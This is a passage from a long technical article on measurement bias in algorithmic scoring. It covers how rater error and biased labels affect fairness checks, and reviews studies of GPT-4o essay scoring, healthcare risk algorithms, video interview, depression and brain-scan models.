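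Rater error hardly affects the raw averages. But unmatched averages also pick up the shrinkage that made Loukina and colleagues' artificial predictor look biased, and Johnson and McCaffrey had worked out its size the year before. If a fair machine score is the best linear prediction of T, a group whose true mean is μ_g above the overall mean gets an average machine score that differs from its human average by

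(r² − 1)μ_g

where r is the correlation between machine and true scores. With r² = 0.7 and a group half a point above average, the difference is −0.15. GPT-4o did squeeze the scale: humans gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave three.

Asian Americans had the highest average human score, 0.6 points above the overall mean. GPT-4o scored them an average of 0.4 points above its own mean. An unbiased scorer would produce that 0.4-point gap if its scores rose by two-thirds of a point for each point of the true human score. If GPT-4o's scores rose faster than that, the same gap would mean a penalty for Asian Americans, and if they rose more slowly, an advantage.

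Rater error distorts the estimated slope. Two human ratings in this essay collection correlate at 0.75, so if the true slope were 0.8, the slope on observed scores would be 0.6. The uncorrected regression would then predict a lead of 0.36 points for Asian Americans, which would suggest that GPT-4o slightly favoured them. The corrected regression would predict a lead of 0.48 points and show a penalty of 0.08.

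A squeezed scale alone probably can't account for every group's results. The 13,121 essays are about half of a public collection called PERSUADE 2.0. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) gives human averages for most of the other half: 3.10 for white students and 2.58 for Black students. If the gap is similar in the GPT-4o half, a slope of two-thirds should have made Black students lose almost 0.2 points less than white students. Both groups lost about 0.9 points. So if that slope explained the apparent penalty for Asian Americans, it would also make GPT-4o look slightly harsh on Black students.

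The direction also varies between scoring systems. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS's older e-rater program tended to give test-takers from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did, and a grader built on BERT in 2021 did the same for Asian Americans on reading questions. The 2024 result therefore doesn't establish a general rule about how machines score Asian American writers.

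### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 5,200 other student essays, and the penalty did not reappear. This time the instructions included a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that had received that score. The model's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. The two averages did differ significantly for most other groups, but the effects were small. GPT-4o's scores for Black students were 0.71 standard deviations below those for Asian and Pacific Islander students, and the human scores showed a gap in the same direction. GPT-4o again used a narrower range of scores than the human raters. The study compared averages without matching essays on quality, but Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing essays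 of equal quality as a next step.

Smaller models trained on human scores can err in the opposite direction. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) trained a separate DeBERTa model for each of seven writing tasks from PERSUADE 2.0. These models tended to favour Asian and Pacific Islander students. On an essay about driverless cars, the difference between standardised human and machine averages exceeded 0.2, twice the usual limit. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the difference to about 0.1.

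The public data contain only one rating per essay, so the researchers did not run a true-score analysis. A rough calculation suggests that rater error wasn't the main cause. For standardised averages, Johnson and McCaffrey's formula for the false difference is

(r_MT − r_HT) × μ_g / σ_T

where the two correlations are those of the machine score and of a single human score with the true score, and σ_T is the standard deviation of true scores. The human correlation is √0.75, or 0.87, and the machine's can't exceed 1. The Asian and Pacific Islander group's average is about 0.3 standard deviations above the overall mean, so the false difference is at most 0.04. Chance is a more serious rival explanation. Each test set had only 15 to 43 students from this group, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.17 for a single task.

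Badola and colleagues trained one DeBERTa model on all seven tasks together, with 10,875 essays. The difference between machine and human averages was 0.16 standard deviations for Asian students, 0.15 for white and Black students and 0.17 for Hispanic students, so it was nearly the same in every group. The larger training set may be the reason, although the two studies also used different measures and test samples.

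Most recent checks still treat the human score as the truth. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes three standard measures, each of which gives the share of variance in scoring errors that group membership explains. One, the conditional score difference, first controls for the human score, so rater error affects it in the way derived above. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) recommends checking that the average signed error is near zero in every subgroup. As with FairTree, a fair model that compresses the range of scores would fail this check if the groups differ in true writing skill.

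*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared English learners with other pupils, using scores that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. The main warning of bias came from the measure that controls for the human score. On this measure, learner status explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variance, which was significant for all three models. For PEG, a traditional scoring program, it explained 0.6%, which was not significant, but PEG's errors were larger for learners than for others. Rater error could account for part of the difference the models showed between learners and other pupils. Agreement between human raters was high, at 0.91, so groups one standard deviation apart would show a false gap of no more than 0.09 standard deviations. But 1% of the variance is also a small effect, equal to a gap of about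 0.2 standard deviations in the scoring errors. The agreement figure comes from only 57 essays.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, reports no bias by gender, task or language of use in its main collection. When the researchers looked separately at essays on which the raters had agreed only weakly, they found small differences by task and language. In one model, language explained 11% of the variance on the conditional measure. Noisier labels would produce this pattern if the language groups differ in skill, but so could a real bias that mainly affects essays that are hard to judge.

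Comparing two models on the same essays avoids much of the problem, because both are evaluated against the same human scores, including any errors in them. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) uses this design to test the effect of giving a model demographic information along with the essay. Scores rose most for groups that included students with disabilities, English learners, and Black and Hispanic students. Random error in the human ratings can't explain that change.

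## What happens when a model is trained on biased labels?

Random error in the labels can make a fair model look biased. Systematic error can instead hide a model's bias, and correcting for unreliability doesn't fix this.

Suppose the extraversion questionnaire has no random error but scores every second-language speaker four points too low. Model A reproduces the questionnaire scores exactly, while model B measures extraversion itself. The table shows two equally extraverted applicants.

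| Applicant | True extraversion | Questionnaire label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language speaker | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second-language speaker | 60 | 56 | 56 | 60 |

Model A predicts the labels perfectly, so it passes every check against them. But if the company uses Model A with a cut-off of 58, it invites only the first applicant. Model B treats the two applicants alike, but the same checks would show a four-point bias in favour of second-language speakers. A team relying on these checks would choose Model A.

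Separation and sufficiency have the same weakness if the analyst treats the questionnaire result as the true outcome. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls such criteria "meaningless or downright misleading" when the discrimination is in the target variable itself. It adds that more data can't repair a poor target. With ten times as many volunteers, model A would only learn the four-point penalty more precisely.

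Real models don't copy labels exactly, so they may inherit only part of the bias. An algorithm that minimises squared error aims for the average label among people with the same features x. If the label is Y = θ + bG + E, where b is the bias, G is 1 in the focal group and E is random error, that average is

E[Y | x] = E[θ | x] + b × P(G = 1 | x)

The last factor is the probability that a person with these features belongs to the focal group. The model can therefore inherit the bias without being given anyone's group, as long as features such as word choice or hesitation help predict it. Suppose the features imply an average probability of 0.9 for second-language speakers and 0.1 for first-language speakers. The inherited gap is then −4 × (0.9 − 0.1), or −3.2 points. Other things being equal, comparing the model's predictions with the labels would make it look slightly generous to second-language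 speakers, because their labels are four points too low.

### Healthcare costs as a label for health

The questionnaire in this example measures the right construct, but its errors differ between groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this label measurement bias. A construct gap arises when the label measures something other than the construct of interest, usually because that label is easier to obtain. According to the article, data alone can't reveal either kind of bias, because a label is biased only in relation to what it is supposed to represent.

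In a 2019 *Science* paper, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health insurers used to help select patients for extra care. The algorithm had a construct gap because it used predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) recount in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* that the scores showed no racial bias when compared with costs, but that Black patients were in worse health than white patients by the time they qualified for a referral. The algorithm therefore gave some healthier white patients priority over sicker Black patients.

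Obermeyer's team could detect the problem because their data included other measures of health, such as the number of chronic conditions. They concluded that the algorithm needed a better proxy than costs. Boeschoten and colleagues objected that a new proxy may also be biased. They proposed treating health as a latent trait and using several imperfect proxies as its indicators, much as a factor model uses questionnaire items.

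They tested the idea on data from Obermeyer's team. They couldn't reproduce the commercial score exactly, so they approximated it using a regression with a lasso penalty, which drops the less useful predictors. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.82. They then adjusted the cost-based score for race by estimating the effect of race and setting everyone's race to the same value when making predictions, so that two patients who differed only in race got the same score. But the racial difference in chronic conditions among patients with equal scores shrank only slightly, because the adjusted score still predicted costs, which was the wrong construct for ranking patients.

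Finally, the researchers replaced costs with latent health. Its eight indicators were total healthcare costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and laboratory measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney function. Most of the racial difference in health among patients with equal scores disappeared. This is encouraging, but the number of chronic conditions was both an indicator of latent health and a measure used to judge the result, so some improvement followed from the design.

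Boeschoten and colleagues also used their model to estimate the DIF of each indicator. At the same level of latent health, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than Black patients' (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). A table caption gives the opposite direction, but the direction in the text is more plausible because it also implies higher blood sugar and blood pressure for Black patients, which a later analysis of the same data found among patients with equal risk scores.

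The number of chronic conditions also had substantial DIF, which supports the objection to relying on one new proxy. But as in any DIF analysis, the size of each estimate depends on which other indicators are assumed to be free of DIF. Allowing for DIF did not make the final risk scores fairer, so most of the improvement came from using several proxies.

### Training on a questionnaire with biased items

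A questionnaire supplies several indicators, so researchers can try to correct its bias before they train a model. *Predicting psychological constructs from biased measurements* reports a simulation study that compared two ways of deriving labels from non-invariant questionnaire answers. The first fits a single factor model to everyone, which ignores the non-invariance. The second, alignment, lets item parameters differ between groups while keeping the groups on a common scale. Models trained on scores from the single factor model reproduced the measurement bias in their predictions. Aligned scores could improve the predictions, but only under certain conditions.

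One likely condition is that most items don't share the same bias. Otherwise alignment, like the minimum-L1 rule, identifies the fair items as the biased ones. Alignment's developers, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén, warn of this in a passage quoted in *IRT studies of many groups*.

Suppose the groups answering the four-item extraversion questionnaire are equally extraverted, every loading is 0.8, and some items have an intercept 0.5 higher in the focal group. The table gives the resulting error in the focal group's average label, in standard deviations of the trait, assuming a large sample and ignoring any shrinkage in the scores.

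| Biased items | Single-group labels | Aligned labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.16 | about 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.47 | about 0.63 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.63 | about 0.63 |

When one of the four items is biased, alignment removes the error. When three are biased, it adjusts the one fair item to match them, which makes the labels worse than they were before alignment. When all four are biased, it doesn't change the labels.

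Alignment also needs enough data to estimate the item parameters. In Asparouhov and Muthén's simulations, alignment's errors grew with the number of groups and the amount of non-invariance, and shrank as group size increased. With 60 groups, the results were satisfactory when each group had 1,000 people and no more than 20% of the parameters were non-invariant. Two groups should be easier to align, but the labels for a small minority group could still be imprecise.

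Even perfectly correcting the labels makes little difference if the model would not have inherited their bias. The formula for inherited bias implies that this happens when the features contain little information about group membership. For instance, a model that predicts test scores from brain scans may inherit less of a test's bias than one that uses interview transcripts, if scans reveal less about a person's first language.

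### One scale for everyone or one for each group

Efforts to remove bias can also remove true differences. Classe and Kern (2024) point out in *Latent variable forests for latent variable score estimation* that a researcher could call almost any personal characteristic irrelevant to the construct. Controlling for it may then make a real group difference look like bias.

Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, show how this can affect a predictive model. They simulated data sets of 1,000 people in which health depended on three health indicators and on latent healthcare costs. Several observed variables measured costs and health. They then assigned each person to one of two race groups, with a probability that depended on latent costs. They varied the strength of this dependence in 61 steps, from none to a level at which the groups'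 average costs differed by about 1.4 standard deviations.

They then calculated latent scores for costs and health in two ways. The first used a common measurement model, with the same parameters for everyone, and preserved group differences. The second used group-specific models that scaled each group separately, so the average cost score was the same in both groups. A lasso regression predicted latent health from the three indicators and the latent cost scores.

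Error in predicting the common health score stayed low with the common cost score, no matter how much the groups differed. With group-specific cost scores, error rose as the true difference between the groups grew. When one group made up only about 15% of the sample, error increased more for that group.

The lasso showed the same pattern when it was given both versions of the cost score. When the target was the common health score, it selected the common cost score in all 61 data sets and the group-specific one in only 12. When the target was the group-specific health score, it selected the group-specific cost score in all 61 and the common one in 26. A model trained to predict labels without group differences thus tends to select inputs that also lack them.

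Kraus and Kern also compared risk scores with the first health indicator in each race group. The groups' curves matched best when both the cost score and the target came from common models. This is weaker evidence than the prediction errors because health also depends on costs in the simulation. Groups with different costs can therefore have the same health but different average values of the indicator, so even a perfect health score would give curves that don't quite match.

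Group-specific scaling did badly because it discarded correct information. Suppose first-language speakers really average 50 on extraversion and second-language speakers 45. If the analyst sets both averages to zero, a second-language speaker with a true level of 50 gets +5, while an equally extraverted first-language speaker gets 0. This correction would make sense only if the five-point difference were entirely measurement bias, or if the company wanted to compare people only with others in their own group.

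The simulated cost and health variables depended on the latent variables and not directly on race, so they worked the same way in both groups. The common model was the right one because there was no item bias to correct. The study therefore doesn't show that a common model is safe when items are biased. In the simulation with non-invariant questionnaires, ignoring the bias passed it on to the predictions. Alignment estimates the difference between the groups' means instead of setting it to zero, as group-specific scaling does. With the right zero point, alignment can correct the items and preserve a true difference.

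In real data, it made little difference whether the model used the common cost score or the group-specific one. Kraus and Kern used about 48,000 observations from Obermeyer's team and defined health by six medical indicators, excluding costs. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the common score and 1.008 with the group-specific score. For white patients, it was 0.5751 with the common score and 0.5755 with the group-specific score. The model's other predictors, such as the number of chronic diseases, may have made the cost score largely redundant.

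Black and white patients with equal risk scores were similar on three of the six health indicators: chronic diseases, cholesterol and kidney function. Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and white patients had higher values on the anaemia measure. A common model with several indicators thus removed much, but not all, of the original problem.

*Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* argues that when items are biased, decisions about people should not be based on a model that ignores the non-invariance or on one that lets items work differently across groups. Accepting this argument would rule out many existing questionnaires as sources of labels, since scalar invariance often failed in the tests by Maassen and colleagues.

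### Biased factor scores from fair items

Even when the measurement model is correct, the factor scores that software calculates from it can be biased. The usual regression method pulls each person's score towards a mean to reduce error. Lai and Tse (2024), in *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?*, show that this creates bias when software uses a different mean and variance for each group, as popular programs do by default. For people with trait level θ in group g, the expected factor score is

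(1 − r_g)μ_g + r_g θ

where μ_g is the group's latent mean and r_g is the reliability of the factor scores in that group. Two people with the same θ can therefore expect different scores if their groups have different means or reliabilities.

Lai and Tse simulated three items that worked identically in two groups. Group 1 had a latent mean of 0 and a variance of 1.6, and group 2 had a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4. The reliabilities were 0.90 and 0.69, which gives these expected scores:

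| True trait level | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.63 |

A simple sum of the three items had the same relationship to the trait in both groups, so the bias came entirely from the scoring. When Lai and Tse biased one item by raising its intercept in group 2 and let the model estimate that difference, the model recovered the correct latent means, but the factor scores still differed between the groups exactly as before. The usual IRT scores that shrink towards a group mean have the same problem.

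Because of this shrinkage, people with equal regression factor scores have the same expected trait level in every group, if the model is correct. Sočan considers this property the most relevant to a practitioner. But the scores don't meet the reverse condition, invariance, which requires that people with the same trait level have the same expected score in every group.

A model trained on such scores has the error in its labels. Suppose the true average is 50 for first-language speakers and 45 for second-language speakers, and the reliability is 0.8. A second-language speaker with a true level of 50 then gets an average label of 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 50 = 49, while an equally extraverted first-language speaker gets 50. If the speaker's group can be inferred from the features, the model can reproduce this one-point penalty, even though every questionnaire item is fair.

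Factor scores can also distort what an algorithm learns about its features. In a supplementary example, *Predicting Factor Scores vs. True Latent Variables*, Lai and Tse simulated 5,000 people per group and a predictor with the same effect on the trait, 0.5, in both groups. They report that using factor scores as the outcome can produce a spurious interaction, in which the predictor seems to work differently in each group. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.69, for example, the effect would shrink to 0.45 in one group and about 0.35 in the other. An algorithm that can model interactions might learn this difference as if it were real.

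One remedy is to calculate everyone's scores with the same latent mean and variance. In Lai and Tse's first example, this gave both groups the same line relating factor scores to the trait. The remedy also works when items differ only in their intercepts and the model accounts for this, but not when loadings or residual variances differ. The shared shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are. The true standardised difference was 0.80, but it was 0.74 with shared scoring and 0.87 with group-specific scoring.

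The Bartlett method avoids shrinkage. If the measurement model is correct, Bartlett scores equal the trait plus random error, so people with the same trait level have the same expected score in every group. The scores are noisier, but random error in a training label mainly makes learning less efficient and doesn't favour either group. Bartlett scores are therefore safer training labels, though an analyst who later matches people on them still has to correct for the random error.

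## What have checks on real predictors found?

Researchers have looked for group differences in models that score job interviews, depression, cognitive ability and essays. The main studies, published between 2021 and 2025, all treat the label as the truth. They compare accuracy or averages between groups. Some also match people on the label, but none fits a latent trait model to the predicted scores. A bias shared by the labels and the predictions would therefore not show up in any of them.

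### Automated video interviews

In an automated video interview, applicants record answers to set questions and a model scores the recordings. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) audited such a model in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, using mock interviews with 511 college students. At least three trained raters judged each student's personality, intelligence and hireability from the videos. The labels were the average ratings, which had a reliability of 0.67. A random forest learned to predict them from about 7,900 features of the students' words, voices and faces, without gender as a feature.

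The audit compared accuracy, averages and selection rates, so it did not test invariance. For extraversion, predictions correlated with ratings at 0.54 among men and 0.42 among women. For conscientiousness, the correlations were 0.23 among men and 0.34 among women. Booth and colleagues thought both differences were suspicious, but with about 190 men and 320 women, each difference is less than two standard errors from zero.

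The averages are stronger evidence. The table shows how far women scored above men, in standard deviations. The last column roughly estimates the gap in predictions we would see if women and men with equal ratings got equal predictions on average. It is the gap in ratings multiplied by the correlation between ratings and predictions.

| Construct | Gap in ratings | Gap in predictions | Gap expected without bias |
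|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Hireability | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Emotional stability | −0.36 | −0.66 | −0.11 |

In every row the model exaggerated the difference the raters saw. Correcting for rater error would increase the expected gaps by half, but they would still be far smaller than the model's. Booth and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of the predictions (about 3 to 6, against 1 to 7 for the ratings) may have inflated the standardised gaps. But that can happen only if the model compresses the differences within each sex while preserving the gap between the sexes. Such a model gives different scores to women and men with equal ratings, which Tay and colleagues call machine-learning measurement bias.

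The researchers also simulated selecting the top 10% on predicted hireability. This selected 11% of the women and 8% of the men, whereas selecting on the ratings took 10% of each. With the predictions, the men's selection rate was 0.70 times the women's, below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. But only about 15 men and 35 women were selected, so chance could easily produce that ratio.

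In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), the same team tried to find out which features were responsible. From 733 interviewees, they chose 262 men and 262 women with nearly identical distributions of rated hireability. They trained one model on words, one on voice, one on face and movement, and a fourth on all of these. They also scored how well each set of features revealed gender, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

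| Features | Correlation with ratings | Women's correlation minus men's | Gender recognition | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Adding voice and visual features to the words barely improved accuracy, but it made gender almost perfectly recognisable. The visual model was the least accurate and had the most unequal selection rates. A difference in ratings can't explain that inequality, because the sample was matched on the label.

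The ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher, so it can't exceed 1. If 52 of these 524 people were picked at random, it would average about 0.82. The combined model's 0.76 is therefore unremarkable, while a ratio as low as 0.52 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The accuracy gaps are also uncertain. The combined model's gap favoured women in all 100 runs, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers split the data. But every run used the same 524 people, so the gap might not recur with other interviewees.

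In later work, Hickman, Tay and Woo's *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (2025) also found words more useful than voice and face: voice and nonverbal behaviour added nothing to what the words already predicted about cognitive ability in mock interviews. But software has to transcribe the words first, and Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that leading transcription software gets Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers'. Those errors may or may not change the final score. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* describes a design that compares transcription accuracy between groups and then looks for bias in the interview scores.

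Employers' own checks tend to compare averages too. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a paper on Amazon's research site, reports that a BERT model's scores for spoken answers correlated with human scores at 0.66 to 0.74 and showed subgroup differences similar to those in the human scores. This similarity is reassuring only to the extent that the human scores were fair.

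### Depression in Facebook posts

People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, which psychologists have taken as a sign of self-focused attention. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the link holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited people who shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. From these, they selected 434 Black and 434 White participants with similar age and gender distributions.

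For each language marker they fitted a regression with severity, race and the interaction of the two:

marker = β₀ + β₁(severity) + β₂(race) + β₃(severity × race) + error

This has the same form as the regression for non-uniform DIF, with a feature in place of an item and the label in place of the matching score. Of the main studies, it comes closest to an invariance test, although it tests the model's inputs rather than its predictions.

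Use of "I" rose with depression severity among White participants but not among Black participants. The researchers also examined 23 topics (groups of related words) that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression in the whole sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the relationship with severity differed by race and appeared only among White participants. In factor analysis terms, these markers have different loadings in the two groups.

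Black participants also used "I" more overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the missing relationship. A model that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would, based on this feature alone, tend to overestimate depression in Black users with few symptoms.

Rai and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group and tested each model on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported severity.

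| Training group | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black | 0.204 | 0.126 |

This part compares only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Black users' scores were too high or too low. But it is evidence against the common explanation that the model learned from the wrong people, because training on Black users didn't help. Models that used BERT's internal representations of the text instead of word counts and topics showed the same pattern.

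Problems with the label, the PHQ-9 score, might explain the weaker correlation among Black users. Rai and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found the PHQ-9 invariant across racial groups, but they did not test this in their own sample, and invariance would not guarantee equal reliability. Still, random error in the label is an unlikely explanation. Correlations are proportional to the square root of the label's reliability, so the questionnaire would have to be only about a tenth as reliable for Black users as for White users to lower the correlation from 0.392 to 0.126.

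Rai and colleagues raise two remaining possibilities, that depression may not show in the language of Black users or that it may show in ways the features missed, such as tone of voice or speech rate. The data are from Facebook, where people choose what to make public, so the result may not hold for a clinical interview.

Studies in other languages also cast doubt on "I" as a general marker of depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) reports no significant association between first-person singular pronouns and severity among Korean patients. Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. The patients were also all diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the marker. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* likewise found these pronouns unimportant, and the researchers point out that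 depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, often omit the subject. Each study covers a single population, so neither tests invariance. But they show how a feature can fail for reasons unrelated to depression when grammar makes the counted word optional.

### Cognitive scores from brain scans

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, studied models that predict cognitive test results from functional MRI. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely the activity of each pair of regions rose and fell together. For most analyses, they labelled each person as a high or low scorer on a test and left out people in the middle. Their main sample was 129 people scanned at Yale, and they repeated the work with 163 people from a UCLA project and 664 from the Human Connectome Project, a study of healthy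 volunteers.

In the Yale data, the models beat chance on 14 of 16 tests. With the best scanning condition for each test, they classified 68% of people correctly on average. The models classified most people correctly nearly every time and a smaller set wrongly nearly every time.

Greene and colleagues found that age, race, education, overall cognitive ability and head movement in the scanner were all related to misclassification among both high and low scorers. Low scorers with more education were misclassified more often (rank correlation of 0.32), and high scorers with more education less often (−0.33). High scorers who did not identify as white were often misclassified as low scorers, and low-scoring white participants as high scorers. The models had no information about race. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a stereotypical profile of a high or low scorer and failed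 for people who didn't fit it.

Analysing high and low scorers separately is a coarse way of matching on the label. It resembles a check for separation, but random error in the test scores affects it too. Even a fair model would misclassify high scorers from a lower-average group more often, because their scores are more likely to have been raised by random error. This error also makes misclassification look consistent, because the researchers compared all of a person's scans with the same test score.

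Greene and colleagues also trained new models only on the people whom the original models had misclassified. When reversed, these models could classify the correctly classified people in another data set, with accuracies of 64% and 76%. The method also worked with the two groups swapped. This result shows that similar brain patterns predict scores in different samples, but it does not show that ability relates to brain activity in opposite ways in two kinds of people. Everyone in the misclassified set has either a low score and a "high" brain pattern or a high score and a "low" one, so a model trained on them alone will learn the relationship backwards, whatever caused the errors.

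The link with personal characteristics doesn't follow from this selection. The models also predicted more than demographics, since brain patterns were still related to most test scores after the researchers controlled for all the characteristics they had measured. The data can't show whether the cognitive tests measured ability equally well in every group. Greene and colleagues note that cultural background and the quality of schooling can affect performance on such tests. If the tests understate some people's ability, some of the predictions counted as failures may be correct.

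### GPT-4o and the writer's first language

Large language models can often guess a writer's characteristics from a text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such guesses are associated with biased essay scores. They used 5,592 essays on six topics from PERSUADE 2.0, which the ETS study of GPT-4o also used. Non-native English speakers wrote 561 of them. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and scored the essay from 1 to 6 using a scoring guide and three examples.

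GPT-4o declined to guess the writer's gender for about 92% of the essays, but it nearly always guessed the first language. Its language guesses were right 82% of the time, averaged over the topics, while always answering "native" would have been right for 90% of the essays. GPT-4o beat this rule on only one topic, distance learning, which accounted for two-thirds of the non-native writers.

For the bias analysis, Yang and colleagues separated essays with a correct guess from those with a wrong or missing one. Among essays with the same human score, the writer's first language explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring errors in the first group and no significant amount in the second. This comparison matches essays on the label, but the researchers also compared average errors without matching. The same checks found almost no bias by gender.

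Splitting the results by whether GPT-4o guessed correctly makes them hard to interpret, because a correct guess is "native" for native writers and "non-native" for non-native writers. The table instead groups them by the guess itself, which makes the pattern clearer. It shows the average scoring errors implied by the overall regression, which doesn't control for the human score. The few missing guesses count as wrong.

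| Writer | GPT-4o guessed "native" | GPT-4o guessed "non-native" |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In both groups, errors were larger for essays that GPT-4o guessed were written by a non-native speaker. GPT-4o did the scoring and guessing in separate sessions, so the guess itself can't have influenced the score. It might have made a similar inference while scoring, or it might respond directly to grammar or vocabulary in a way that human raters don't. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to use the same essay and change only what they tell the model about the writer.

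The paper also doesn't define whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low, though the errors must have a sign because some of the published averages are negative. Among the writers GPT-4o identified correctly, the non-native writers may well be weaker than the native speakers, so random error in the human ratings could account for part of the 9.3%.

*Invisible Filters* (2025) compares the scores that language models gave to anonymised interview transcripts from India and the UK, without matching the transcripts in any way. GPT-4o scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same on all but self-promotion. The researchers see a possible preference for Western ways of speaking, but the averages would also differ if the two sets of interviews differed in quality. The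 researchers also ran a regression that controlled for properties of the text. This can't settle whether the models are biased, because a bias against a way of speaking would work through those same properties.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now old models, and a result for one model may not hold for another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* also compared the simulated answers of four newer models, which worked from each person's demographic details and memories of the COVID-19 pandemic. It found 23 non-invariant items between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and none between Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.5 Plus. This is not evidence of demographic bias, but it suggests that a company should repeat an audit when it switches models.

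### Where the bias enters

To find out which stage of a predictor causes a group difference, researchers have to change one stage and keep the others fixed. The four bodies of work do this to different degrees.

In the interview study, the ratio of selection rates fell from 0.87 with words to 0.52 with visual features, while the people, ratings and algorithm stayed the same. Booth and colleagues argue that a fixed model can't itself be a source of bias, since it always gives the same prediction for the same features. That depends partly on how "source of bias" is defined. The model's weights determine how much a cue to gender changes the score, and Tay, who worked on both papers, counts training as a separate stage in the later framework based on the lens model.

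In the depression study, training on a different group changed the model's weights but did not improve predictions for Black users. This suggests that the problem comes from users' behaviour, or from a choice of features that misses the relevant behaviour. The essay results also suggest that the text itself matters, since prediction errors were also larger for native speakers whose essays read like a non-native speaker's.

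Greene and colleagues varied the algorithm, the scanning condition and the map of brain regions, and the models misclassified largely the same people each time, so the choice of algorithm is an unlikely cause. Head movement, which distorts scans, had the strongest relationship with misclassification among both high and low scorers. This would suggest a fault in the features, but the pattern persisted when the researchers added further controls for movement.

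None of these studies replaced the label with a different measure of the same construct, so they provide the least evidence about bias in the labels. Rai and colleagues could have compared the questionnaire with clinicians' diagnoses, for example, and Booth and colleagues could have compared ratings of extraversion with the students' own answers to a questionnaire.

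## Does an invariant score also predict equally well and select fairly?

The checks on interview, depression and essay models mostly compared the groups' accuracy, averages or selection rates. If the groups differ in the trait, a score without measurement bias generally won't be equal across groups on all of these measures. Many people might expect it to be, since they would call an algorithm fair if the measures were equal for every group.

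### Three criteria for decisions

Let D be 1 if a company selects an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Let Q be the true outcome, which is 1 if the person is qualified (would do the job well) and 0 otherwise. G is the person's group. Machine-learning researchers mostly discuss three criteria:

Independence: P(D | G) = P(D)

Separation: P(D | Q, G) = P(D | Q)

Sufficiency: P(Q | D, G) = P(Q | D)

Independence means equal selection rates. It ignores qualifications, so a company that drew names from a hat would satisfy it.

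Separation means that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group, and so do unqualified people. The first chance is the test's sensitivity and the second is its false positive rate. (Specificity is one minus the false positive rate.)

Sufficiency compares people who received the same decision. Among those selected, the share who are qualified (the positive predictive value) must be the same in every group. The share of rejected people who are unqualified (the negative predictive value) must also be the same.

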